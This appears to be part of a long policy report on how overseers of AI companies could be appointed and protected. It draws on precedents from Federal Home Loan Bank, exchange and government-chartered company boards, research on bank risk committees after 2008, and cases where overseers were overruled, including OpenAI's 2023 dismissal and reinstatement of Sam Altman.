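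| Scheme | Public or independent seats | Who chooses | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Home Loan Banks, just before the 2008 change | 6 of 14 under the standard design | The regulator | 3 years |
| Federal Home Loan Banks, since 2008 | At least 40% independent, including two public-interest directors | The bank's board nominates and its members elect | 4 years, at most three full terms in a row |
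| US securities exchanges | At least one | The law doesn't specify | The law doesn't specify |
| US futures exchanges | At least 35% under the regulator's standard | The exchange | The standard doesn't specify |
| Indian stock exchanges | At least as many as the shareholders' directors | The exchange proposes and the regulator approves | 3 years, renewable once |
| Comsat, as founded | 3 of 15 | The US president, with the Senate's consent | 3 years |
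| Fannie Mae, until 2008 | 5 of 18 | The US president | 1 year |

### When the regulator appointed

The Federal Home Loan Banks are eleven regional cooperatives owned by their members, about 6,500 banks, credit unions, insurers and other lenders. The cooperatives borrow cheaply, helped by tax exemptions and by investors' belief that the government would rescue them, and lend the money to members to support housing and community development.

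The regulator of the Federal Home Loan Banks appointed some of each bank's directors from the system's creation in 1932. The number grew from two to six, according to *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2015), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. From 1989, two of the six had to come from organizations with a record of representing consumers or communities.

This method failed because the government stopped using it. The Bush administration blocked new appointments for three years while it pressed Congress to tighten supervision of government-sponsored housing companies. National Mortgage News reported that by late December 2006, 57 of the seats were vacant and only 25 directors were still serving. The regulator, then called the Federal Housing Finance Board, extended those directors' terms by a year, days before they were due to end. It acted under pressure from Democrats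 in Congress, two of whom had warned that seats making up 40% of the boards would soon be vacant.

The president's allies only had to wait for the public directors' terms to run out. They didn't have to abolish the public directors' seats or win an argument about them.

In 2007 the Finance Board decided that each bank would nominate candidates and the Board would appoint from the list or ask for more names. The Federal Housing Finance Board's *Federal Home Loan Bank Appointive Directors* (2007) records a disagreement over how many names to require. One commenter wanted at least two for every seat, especially the community seats, to give the banks less control over who was appointed. Others answered that good candidates would not apply if half of them were sure to be rejected. The Finance Board let the banks submit one name per seat, reasoning that its power to reject nominees would protect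 directors' independence.

A regulator's power to appoint a director is limited when it receives only one acceptable name, because it can only appoint that person or leave the seat empty while it asks for another. It needs at least two acceptable names to choose between candidates.

### When the members elected

Congress replaced this arrangement in July 2008. The U.S. Code's *§ 1427. Directors* requires that officers or directors of member institutions hold a majority of each bank's board and that independent directors hold at least two-fifths. At least two of the independent directors must have more than four years' experience representing consumer or community interests in banking, credit, housing or financial protection. No independent director may work for a member or for anyone else who borrows from the bank.

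An election has several stages:

1. The bank's board consults its Advisory Council, a group of 7 to 15 people from community and nonprofit organizations, and nominates candidates.
2. The regulator, since 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), checks their qualifications. It can comment on a nominee but does not formally approve or reject anyone.
3. The members vote. Each has as many votes as the shares it must hold, up to the average for members in its state, so a few giant lenders cannot decide the result alone.
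4. A candidate without an opponent needs at least 20% of all the votes that members could cast.

If a director leaves early, the remaining directors can elect a replacement for the rest of the term, even if too few remain for an ordinary board meeting. This prevents the kind of paralysis that the White House caused.

Lenders in this system elect the directors who are supposed to speak for the lenders' customers. This is odd, but GAO found that those involved liked it. GAO surveyed all 189 directors who served in 2014, and 178 replied. Of the 165 who commented on the switch to elections, 81% were favorable, and many said that boards could now pick people with skills the boards lacked. Representatives of the Advisory Councils told GAO that they had gained a larger role in finding and vetting candidates.

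However, the survey is weak evidence that elections served the public. Sitting directors have a reason to approve of the process that put them on the board, and GAO asked about skills and satisfaction, not whether elected directors voted differently from appointed ones.

In 2014, few of the banks' boards had chosen to have more public-interest directors than the law required. According to GAO's report, the 12 banks that existed then had 26 between them, two more than the legal minimum of 24. Under the current regulations on eCFR, each bank's board decides how many of its independent seats are public-interest seats, as long as there are at least two.

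Independent directors chaired five of the 12 boards in 2014, and one of those five chairs was a public-interest director. Their pay rose after Congress removed the legal caps, from at most $18,236 for an ordinary director in 2008 to an average of $65,833 in 2013. GAO reports that 69% of the directors who responded thought this had raised skill levels. But higher pay also makes a seat harder to give up, and an independent director who wants another term needs a nomination from the board they serve on.

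FHFA's *FHLBank System at 100* (2024) found little agreement about whether the banks were serving the public. Most members thought the system needed no changes, but housing advocates, small credit unions and community lenders asked whether the banks had strayed from their public purpose. FHFA wanted to clarify that a public-interest director must have advocated for consumers or communities, or otherwise acted mainly for their direct benefit. This suggests that some banks had been choosing directors without that record.

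The agency included this in a proposed rule, *Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors and Executive Management* (2024). The rule would also have made directors from member institutions wait two years before taking an independent seat. It would have let two-thirds of a board remove a director for cause, including poor performance. A board could have used that power to remove a director who never came to meetings, or one whom the other directors found annoying.

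None of this took effect, because FHFA withdrew the proposal in October 2025 in the notice *Enterprise Liquidity Requirements; Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors* (2025).

### Removing the seat instead of the director

By then the agency had used a different power, which was to change the size of the boards. The law sets each board at 13 directors "or such other number as the Director [of FHFA] determines appropriate". In June 2025 FHFA's director, William Pulte, signed *Designation of Federal Home Loan Bank Directorships for 2026* (2025), which abolished 24 seats at the end of the year. Twelve of those seats belonged to independent directors. Eight of the twelve had time left on their terms, including three with three years left out of four.

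American Banker's *Pulte slashes Federal Home Loan Bank board seats* reported that nine of the eleven banks lost seats. The banks in New York, Chicago and San Francisco lost four each. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution said a charitable reading was that the boards had grown "big and bloated", but that Pulte had lost the benefit of the doubt by pursuing the president's opponents. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, thought the size of a board mattered less than "who is allowed to continue to serve, who is removed."

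The case for smaller Federal Home Loan Bank boards was reasonable. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) had planned to study board size under the previous administration, and independent directors still hold 67 of the 158 seats (42%). Every bank must also keep two public-interest directors. FHFA's *Designation of Federal Home Loan Bank Directorships for 2027* (2026) left the totals unchanged.

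Even so, the order exposes a gap in the 2008 reform, which took away the regulator's power to choose independent directors but left it the power to decide how many there would be. GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2019) reports that FHFA had earlier used this power in the other direction, letting some banks add an independent director to make their boards more diverse. Directors from the member institutions hold a majority on each bank's board, and American Banker reported that the board would have to decide which director left when two had terms ending on the same date.

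The equivalent at an AI company would be a rule that protects each overseer from dismissal but lets someone else reduce the number of seats. Anyone checking how overseers are appointed and removed should therefore also find out who sets that number.

### Exchanges: independent of whom?

Stock and futures exchanges write and enforce rules for the firms that trade on them, and also earn money from those firms' business. US law is meant to limit this conflict of interest through the exchanges' boards.

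Section 6(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act requires very little. At least one director of a stock exchange must be "representative of issuers and investors" and have no association with an exchange member, broker or dealer. A single director can represent both investors and issuers, the companies whose shares trade on the exchange, even though their interests often differ, for example over how much a company must disclose. The Act guarantees the exchange's members a fair part in selecting directors but gives investors no vote on the director who represents them. It also sets no term for the seat and grants no special right to information.

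In July 2006, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures exchanges, proposed that public directors make up at least half of an exchange's board. The final standard, adopted in February 2007, lowered this to 35%. The agency later put the standard on hold while it decided how to define a public director, then lifted the stay (CFTC, 2009).

The 35% figure is part of a voluntary safe harbor. An exchange that adopts the whole package satisfies its legal duty to minimize conflicts of interest, while any other exchange must show the CFTC that it complies in another way, as Investment Executive explained.

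A public director at a futures exchange qualifies mainly by having no material relationship with the exchange, and does not need to have represented traders, farmers or anyone else. A public-interest director at a Federal Home Loan Bank, by contrast, needs a history of speaking for a particular group. Independence helps a director object to decisions, but a director without a constituency may not know which ones to object to. The Trust has a similar problem, since its trustees are well protected from financial conflicts but none of them specializes in AI safety.

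Public directors with 35% of the votes can't win a vote on their own. The CFTC partly solved this by giving them full control of one subject, the exchange's regulatory program. The package requires a regulatory oversight committee, made up only of public directors, that oversees the program "on behalf of the board" (Mondaq, *Regulatory Oversight Committee*). Under the CFTC's guidance, the exchange's chief regulatory officer reports directly to this committee. The committee also reviews the budget, hiring and pay of the staff who police the market, and prepares an annual assessment for the board and the CFTC.

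No public document gives either AI body as much. If OpenAI copied this arrangement, its head of safety systems would report to the Safety and Security Committee, and management could not cut that person's pay or staff without the Committee's review. It is hard to say how much the CFTC's standard has improved futures markets, because the agency also supervises the exchanges directly. But the standard offers a way to make a minority of outside directors useful, by giving them one job and the staff who do it.

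### India's National Stock Exchange

India has tried a stronger method. Its securities regulator, SEBI, requires an exchange's board to have at least as many public-interest directors as directors who represent shareholders. The exchange proposes the public-interest directors, SEBI must approve them, and one of them must chair the board.

Events at the National Stock Exchange, India's largest, tested this arrangement. Chitra Ramkrishna ran the exchange from 2013 until December 2016. In February 2022 SEBI found that she had shared confidential information about it, including its financial plans, with an unidentified person she described as a yogi living in the Himalayas. SEBI also found serious irregularities in how she had hired and promoted a senior adviser on very high pay.

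The board's response was the more important failure for anyone designing an oversight body. SEBI found that the directors had learned of the emails by the time Ramkrishna left. They kept the discussion out of the minutes and let her resign. Public-interest directors approved by SEBI sat on the board and chaired it, but the board did not report the matter to SEBI.

The scandal shows that a regulator can choose a director and then learn nothing from that director. People who join a board usually come to think of its secrets as theirs to protect. SEBI could have had a stronger claim to the information if each public-interest director had been personally required to report serious misconduct to it, without needing the board's agreement. One scandal cannot show that approval by a regulator makes boards worse, and a board without public-interest directors might have done no better.

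### Directors chosen by the president

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that would run commercial satellites. The president named three of its 15 directors, telephone and other communications companies elected six, and the remaining stockholders elected six. The president's appointees had the same vote as the other directors, but no veto, staff of their own or separate instructions about their role.

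Fannie Mae, a stockholder-owned company with a government charter, buys mortgages from lenders. Until 2008 the president appointed five of its 18 directors, each for a single year. Some had to come from home building, mortgage lending and real estate. Those industries do well when Fannie Mae buys more mortgages, so these appointees were hardly neutral.

Presidents also used such seats to reward allies. In 2000 Bill Clinton appointed Rahm Emanuel, a former White House adviser, to the board of Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's smaller competitor. According to National Mortgage News, the next administration stopped all appointments as part of its plan to reform regulation of the two companies, and Congress abolished the presidential seats in 2008.

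The public directors did not prevent a large accounting scandal at Fannie Mae. Its regulator found serious violations in 2004, and the company eventually reduced its reported past profits by about $6 billion. The directors elected by stockholders also missed the problem, so the episode is weak evidence about which method finds better people. It does suggest that one-year appointees who depend on management for information are unlikely to uncover something management has hidden.

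### Whom a public director serves

The laws that founded Comsat and Fannie Mae left open whether a director appointed by the president should vote for a decision that would be good for the company but bad for the public.

One view is that public directors must put the public first. Otherwise their appointment has no purpose, because stockholders can already choose people to look after the company. The opposing view is that a board cannot work if some members serve an outsider, because executives would stop speaking frankly in front of them and would hold the real discussions without them. Stockholders could also sue a director who voted against the company's interests.

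Regulators of the Federal Home Loan Banks have taken the second view. The Finance Board wrote in 2007 that directors "owe fiduciary duties to the Bank" and that it would appoint only people who would serve the bank's best interests. FHFA also describes the directors' duty as acting in the interest of the bank. A public-interest director at one of these banks therefore has no public duty, despite having a public background. Such a director can tell the board what a rural borrower needs and argue that meeting the need is good business, but has little room to insist if it plainly isn't.

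Changing the company's purpose can avoid the problem. FHFA planned to make carrying out the banks' public mission a core responsibility of the whole board. Every director could then support the mission without being disloyal.

The AI companies' charters go further than the laws that governed Comsat and Fannie Mae in letting directors put public safety ahead of profit. Releasing a model might earn a billion dollars but carry a small risk of serious harm to strangers, for which the company would probably never have to pay. A public director at an ordinary corporation would struggle to justify voting against the release. Anthropic's directors can weigh the harm against the money, and those of OpenAI's for-profit company must ignore the money when deciding questions of safety. The charters are better than the older laws on this point, but their weakness is in who gets to apply them.

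A wider duty also doesn't settle what directors may tell outsiders. An overseer may be free to vote against a release but still have to keep quiet after losing the vote. The Federal Home Loan Banks partly address this through Advisory Councils, which meet with board representatives at least quarterly and send the regulator their own annual analysis of their bank's community lending. This gives the regulator a view from the public's side without requiring a director to speak out against the board.

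### Choosing a method for an AI company

A regulator has the best claim to appoint overseers when it knows the industry and has some protection from politics. It owes management nothing and can compare candidates across companies. The United States has no such regulator for AI. The nearest substitutes are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already supervise the OpenAI Foundation as a charity. Requiring their consent to the Committee's members would make it harder for the Foundation's board to fill the Committee with friends of management. But it would also give two elected politicians a say in which models OpenAI can release, and either might delay a nominee over an unrelated dispute.

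Presidential appointment is probably the worst method for an AI company, even though the president has a broader democratic mandate than any other appointer. Presidents have used board seats as rewards and bargaining chips. They would be more tempted to do so at a company whose models many government agencies want to use and whose products can shape what voters read. A president who disliked the overseers' caution could replace them with people who would approve anything, or leave the seats empty.

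Election by owners suits the Federal Home Loan Banks better than it would suit Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank's members own it, borrow from it and lose money if it fails, so they have good reason to elect careful directors. They have less reason to elect someone who will push the bank to spend more on poor neighborhoods. An AI company's stockholders have even less reason to elect cautious overseers, because they profit from early releases. At Anthropic, the founders would in practice decide any vote of the stockholders as a whole.

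Employees know more than stockholders do, but their dependence on management makes them better suited to confirming a candidate than to finding one.

Letting sitting overseers choose their successors, as the Trust does, keeps out both politicians and management. No president can freeze the Trust's appointments, and the history of the Federal Home Loan Banks makes that a bigger advantage than it may first appear. But the trustees have still gone three years without filling all five of their seats. They also have no one to tell them that they keep choosing the same sort of person. The Federal Home Loan Banks let sitting directors fill a seat only until the current term ends, after which the replacement has to win an election. This keeps the board full without letting it choose its own members indefinitely.

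A mixture of these looks safer than any one alone. The trustees could keep the right to nominate, putting forward at least two people for each seat, and an outside body with knowledge of AI, such as a national academy of sciences, would confirm one of them. If the trustees had not filled a seat within six months, the outside body would fill it. Matheny's seat would then have stayed empty for about six months at most, instead of a year and a half. The trust agreement would have to fix the number of seats so that no one who preferred fewer trustees could reduce it.

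## Deciding what overseers must know: evidence from bank boards after 2008

Whoever appoints an AI company's overseers has to decide how much weight to give independence and expertise. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in its profits, but none of them is an AI specialist. Whether that is a sensible trade-off depends on how far independence alone restrains risk and what expertise adds.

Banks offer the best evidence on both points. Like an AI company, a bank can do great harm to people who don't own it, and its directors must judge technical risks that other people created. The 2007–2008 financial crisis also hit hundreds of banks at once, so researchers could compare the boards of banks that did badly with those of banks that did less badly. Most of these researchers measured the damage by stock returns, which show what a bank's owners lost but little of the harm to everyone else.

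### Independent boards lost more money

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) found that financial firms with more independent boards had lower stock returns during the crisis. Many people had blamed the crisis on directors who were too close to management, which would imply that firms with more independent boards should have done better. The paper compared the makeup of boards in December 2006 with stock returns from January 2007 to September 2008 at 296 banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. The average stock lost 29%. After allowing for country, industry, size, debt and earlier returns, firms whose share of independent directors was 10 percentage points higher had returns about 4 percentage points lower.

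Their loose definition of independence covers any director who isn't a full-time employee, including one whose own company does business with the bank. By that definition, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Altman is independent.

Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, got a similar result for 98 large banks in 20 countries between July 2007 and December 2008. They scored each board on 25 features that governance advisers consider good for shareholders, such as independence, openness and the makeup of committees. Returns were about 5 percentage points lower for each extra point. The worst-performing quarter scored about 3 points higher than the best-performing quarter, which would account for roughly 15 percentage points of the 71-percentage-point gap between their average returns.

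In the same study, a typical difference in a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, was also associated with about 15 points of return. The finding about boards held in Beltratti and Stulz's larger version of the study, *The credit crisis around the globe* (2012). Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* reports that the larger version covered 164 banks in 32 countries.

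### Whose side the directors were on

Beltratti and Stulz suspect that these boards were doing what stockholders wanted. Stockholders keep the gains from a gamble but can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95. It can play safe or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $15.

| Outcome | Bank's assets | Stockholders' share | Lenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
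| Plays safe | $100 | $5 | $95 |
| Gambles and wins | $115 | $20 | $95 |
| Gambles and loses | $85 | $0 | $85 |

On average the gamble adds nothing to the bank's assets, but it doubles stockholders' expected payoff from $5 to $10. That gain comes at the expense of the lenders, or of the government if it has insured their deposits. A director who is independent of management and loyal to stockholders has good reason to vote for the gamble. Managers may be more cautious, because they could lose their jobs if the bank fails.

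In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), Beltratti and Stulz found that the banks whose stock had done best in 2006 lost the most in the crisis. This fits the idea that investors had liked the risks these banks took until those risks led to losses.

Erkens and colleagues found only half of this pattern. Firms in which big investment funds held more shares had taken more risk before the crisis, but firms whose boards were more independent had not, whether risk was measured by their estimated chance of default or by swings in their stock price.

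Independent boards raised more capital once the crisis had begun. Selling new shares at very low prices is expensive for existing stockholders, but it makes a firm's debts safer. Around the time a firm announced such a sale, its stock fell about 2% relative to the market, and the cost of insuring its debt against default fell slightly. When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, they could no longer detect a link between board independence and poor returns.

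On this reading, the independent directors cost stockholders money by making their firms safer. Among firms whose shares had fallen about as far, those that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis, though the statistical evidence is weak. A researcher who scored boards only by stock returns would count these boards as failures, even though a taxpayer might well say they had overseen their firms well.

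The two explanations are hard to separate. In a small check on 41 banks, Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards tended to have larger writedowns, the losses a bank admits on its assets, but did not tend to raise more capital. They took this as a sign of riskier assets. Erkens and colleagues also found larger writedowns at firms with independent boards, but they note that independent directors may have made management admit losses sooner. Beltratti and Stulz doubt this because banks that had already admitted their losses should have suffered less in the panic after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, but banks with shareholder-friendly boards suffered more.

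Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, report, however, that US commercial banks with more independent boards took less risk between 2003 and 2008. So independence probably isn't harmful in itself. But a director's independence from management doesn't determine whom the director should serve, which at most banks was the stockholders.

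### Experts were comfortable with risk

There is surprisingly little good evidence for the obvious remedy after the crisis, which was to put more people who understood finance on bank boards. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton and colleagues, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors had taken more risk before the crisis. Those banks did slightly better in good times but much worse when the crisis came. The pattern was strongest at larger banks, which also entered the crisis with thinner capital.

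Minton and colleagues suggest two reasons but did not test them against each other. Experts may understand better than other directors how much stockholders gain from risk, as in the example above. Or they may be so used to complicated products that they no longer worry about them. As far as their data allowed, the researchers ruled out a third explanation, that powerful chief executives picked compliant experts to approve a strategy already chosen.

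Evidence from Germany makes the second reason more plausible. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk but earned no more. Customers own these banks and have little to gain from a rising share price, so loyalty to stockholders is a weak explanation for the extra risk. Froneberg and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.

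By contrast, Mateus found in a study of 72 listed European banks that those that performed better in the crisis had more banking experts on their supervisory boards. The disagreement may come partly from how studies define expertise, since researchers have to infer it from directors' résumés. A résumé can show that a director once ran a bank's finances, but not whether they spent that time looking for risks or selling mortgages.

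### Risk officers with real authority

The evidence on bank staff who measure risk is more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US banks, which included the chief risk officer's standing and pay and the experience and activity of the board committee overseeing risk. They had data for 72 of the 100 largest bank holding companies, according to an early draft of Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*. During the crisis, banks with higher pre-crisis scores had fewer bad loans, better returns and smaller losses on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010 as a whole, a higher score in one year was also associated with smaller extreme losses in the next.

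Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that US banks did better in the 2007–2008 crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Having a risk committee made no difference in their main results. Standard measures of good governance, including board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

This is what we would expect if the problem was that bad news did not reach the board. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to criticize the boss's plans to the boss, while one who reports to the board can take the same criticism to people who can overrule the boss.

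Both studies have the same weakness, though, because no one assigned strong risk officers to banks at random. A bank may hire a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case it would have done well with a weaker one too. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk function is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Ellul and Yerramilli's longer record reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

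### Making banks set up risk committees

Governments acted before the research was available. In Britain, David Walker's review of bank governance for the government (2009) recommended that the largest listed banks have a board risk committee separate from the audit committee, and that a bank need its board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer. It also recommended that outside directors of a major bank give it at least 30 to 36 days a year, and that they have dedicated support when they need advice beyond what the board normally receives.

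In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have risk committees. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. At least one committee member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm, but the others need not. Rossi (2024), who writes on bank risk, complains that the official guidance on qualifications asks for little more than sufficient skills.

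*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the American rule. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in its sample above the later $10 billion threshold already had a risk committee. These banks were no less risky and performed no better in 2007 and 2008 than the others.

They then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each bank before and after it set up a committee. Banks that did so in 2010 or later, when the law required it, showed no fall in risk. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion, partly by comparing banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, which should otherwise be similar.

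Banks that had voluntarily set up a committee before 2010 had smaller losses on their worst days but larger everyday swings in their stock price. The clearest benefit appeared where committee members had risk expertise. Having experts in half the committee's seats, rather than none, was associated with bad loans lower by about a quarter of 1% of assets. That is a large difference, since bad loans at banks with committees averaged about half of 1% of assets in 2006.

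This evidence has limits. Anyone with an MBA counts as an expert. The researchers tested eight outcomes, so some of the results could be due to chance. Their 2021 draft also found no drop in risk, even at the banks that acted voluntarily. The finding that compulsory committees did not reduce risk is more dependable because it appears in both versions.

Stulz and colleagues don't think compulsory committees are just for show. Part of their evidence comes from long interviews in 2017 with 19 people who chaired risk committees, 14 of them at banks. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer, and they often spoke to that officer without the chief executive present. However, regulatory business took up more than half of their meeting time. They rated how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from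 1 (never) to 5.

The interviewees were describing their own work, and the researchers found most of those interviewed for the 2021 draft through direct or indirect contacts. The low level of disagreement is as hard to interpret as the lack of open conflict at Anthropic and OpenAI.

A good committee might also lead a bank to take more risk, as the 2021 draft explains with an example. Suppose a bank's traders could lose $100 million on a very bad day. If directors don't trust the bank's figures, they may think the true number is anywhere from $75 million to $125 million, and set a tight limit. A committee that checks the figures might narrow that range to $90–110 million. The board could then reasonably let the traders take more risk.

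Directors' decisions may matter more than whether they have a committee. According to *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, banks whose boards adopted explicit practices for setting how much risk to accept performed better and had smaller extreme losses. Here too, the association could arise because careful banks both adopt such practices and get better results for other reasons.

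### Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Henry Kaufman, an economist famous on Wall Street for gloomy forecasts, chaired Lehman's risk committee. His expertise was no use because the committee hardly met and the person who could have briefed it had lost her post. The committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007, according to a 2009 OECD report by Grant Kirkpatrick. Lehman was investing heavily in commercial property at the time. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had warned against taking on too much risk. In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government policy, according to the 2011 report of the US commission that investigated the crisis.

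Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its risk committee had met 18 times the year before. The bank had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers noticed the losses and withdrew their money within days.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not made management deal with them. When the bank's own model showed that rising rates would hurt earnings, management changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. Management had little evidence for the change, which made the risk look smaller. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote in his introduction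 to the review that the directors "failed to oversee senior leadership and hold them accountable" (quoted in *Boards of Banks*, 2026).

Two other banks that collapsed that spring, Signature and First Republic, also had separate risk committees. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) relays one writer's theory that the other directors had probably stopped worrying about risk because a committee was there to do it. Three failures can't prove this, since nearly every large bank had a risk committee by then, including the ones that survived. But they show that a count of meetings reveals little. Two meetings a year is plainly too few, but a committee that meets 18 times may be working hard or may be studying the wrong figures.

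### When outsiders can't see in

Silicon Valley Bank's directors depended on what management told them, as most outside directors do. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) measured how much this matters at US public companies. They used rules introduced in the early 2000s, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, which forced some companies to add outside directors while others already had enough. Because the rules drove the change, the companies' own prospects are less likely to have caused it, which makes this a stronger test than most of the bank studies.

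On average, the extra outsiders made little difference to performance, but it improved at companies that outsiders could understand easily and got worse at companies that they could not. The researchers judged how easy a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how much their earnings forecasts disagreed, and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be.

By that kind of measure, frontier AI companies must be among the hardest to understand. Well-informed outsiders disagree about what the next model will be able to do, and often about what the current one can do. Adding independent overseers without giving them better information could therefore make decisions worse. They might, for example, block harmless work and fail to notice dangerous work. The result concerns profits, so it doesn't prove that safety would suffer too. But someone who can't follow the business well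 enough to judge its profits is probably no better at judging its dangers.

Outsiders may also lose some of their independence through the way they are chosen. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors at large US companies from 1996 to 2010 who had joined after the current chief executive took office. As that share rose, boards paid chief executives more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. Directors who were independent on paper but had joined under the current chief executive behaved much as if they weren't independent.

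The measure is flawed because the share tends to rise the longer a chief executive stays, and successful ones stay longer, so some of those boards may have had less reason to dismiss anyone. It works even less well for companies still run by their founders. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive from the start, so every outside director and trustee has joined during his tenure.

At OpenAI the measure picks out one overseer, Adam D'Angelo. He joined the board in 2018, the year before Altman became chief executive, and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Everyone else on the Safety and Security Committee joined later. That doesn't make them Altman's allies, since the Committee has formally delayed models under Kolter. The date an overseer joined is a proxy for who chose them, and at these two companies outsiders can often find that out.

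### What carries over to AI companies

The findings about risk officers apply best to AI companies, even though they come from observational studies, because bad news was also not passed on at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. An AI company's head of safety could report to the overseers, as a futures exchange's chief regulatory officer does. The head of safety could also meet them without the chief executive and be dismissed only with their agreement. This arrangement would matter even more at OpenAI, where the Committee has no known staff of its own.

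Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to avoid the banks' trouble with stockholders. Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, and OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions. Independent bank directors had no such instruction. If Beltratti and Stulz are right that loyalty to stockholders made bank boards more willing to take risks, these rules address the cause.

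The bank studies are a reason not to choose overseers who are all used to the same risks. A researcher who has spent twenty years making models more capable may be interested in a strange result that would alarm an outsider, a bit like the financial experts who had stopped worrying about complicated mortgage products. Someone who has spent those years looking for ways that models fail is closer to a good risk officer. An embedded body needs at least one such person, plus colleagues with enough distance from the field to ask why a risk is worth taking. Nothing in the bank research suggests that a board of laypeople would be safer, so Anthropic's trustees can't use it to justify doing without a specialist.

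The example of the traders' limit has a less comfortable parallel in AI companies. Better tests of a model may persuade careful overseers to approve a release they would otherwise have held back. That could be the right decision, so counting the models they delay is not a good way to judge overseers.

The effect sizes in these studies do not carry over to AI companies. A bank's losses show up in its accounts within a few years, and there are hundreds of banks to compare. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the worst harms people fear from these models have not happened. If an AI company's overseers delayed a model by two months, a study using the bank researchers' methods would count the investors' losses but miss any harm the delay prevented. Stock returns similarly made the banks that raised capital in 2008 look badly run.

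## How inside overseers have been overruled, bypassed or disbanded

Most of the bank boards that did badly in 2008 missed a danger or went along with it. Overseers can also see a danger and act on it but fail to prevail. Companies and their owners have overruled overseers, bypassed them and disbanded them. Other oversight bodies have survived but have real power over only a small part of the business.

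| Body | Strongest power | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors forced it to take him back within five days |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Block uses of the brand | The owner gave away the disputed business, and a later owner changed the rules on who could serve |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Investigate and publish | Google absorbed the unit and ended the panel |
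| Google's 2019 advisory council | Advise | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | Advise | The company announced a weapon after the board had opposed a small trial of it |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | Approve releases | Microsoft ran a test without asking it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrule decisions on individual posts | Meta's general policies lie outside its binding power |
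| Facebook's privacy committee | Approve and remove privacy compliance officers | It cannot stop a product |

### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, the other director, resigned in protest.

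On paper, OpenAI's directors had about as much power as overseers could want, because the nonprofit controlled the business outright and no investor could remove a director. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", as the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

The directors told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about Altman's dismissal only minutes before announcing it. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital spent the weekend pressing for his return. The directors refused, telling staff that the dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and appointed their second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept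 the offer unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Two days later the board announced Altman's return. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

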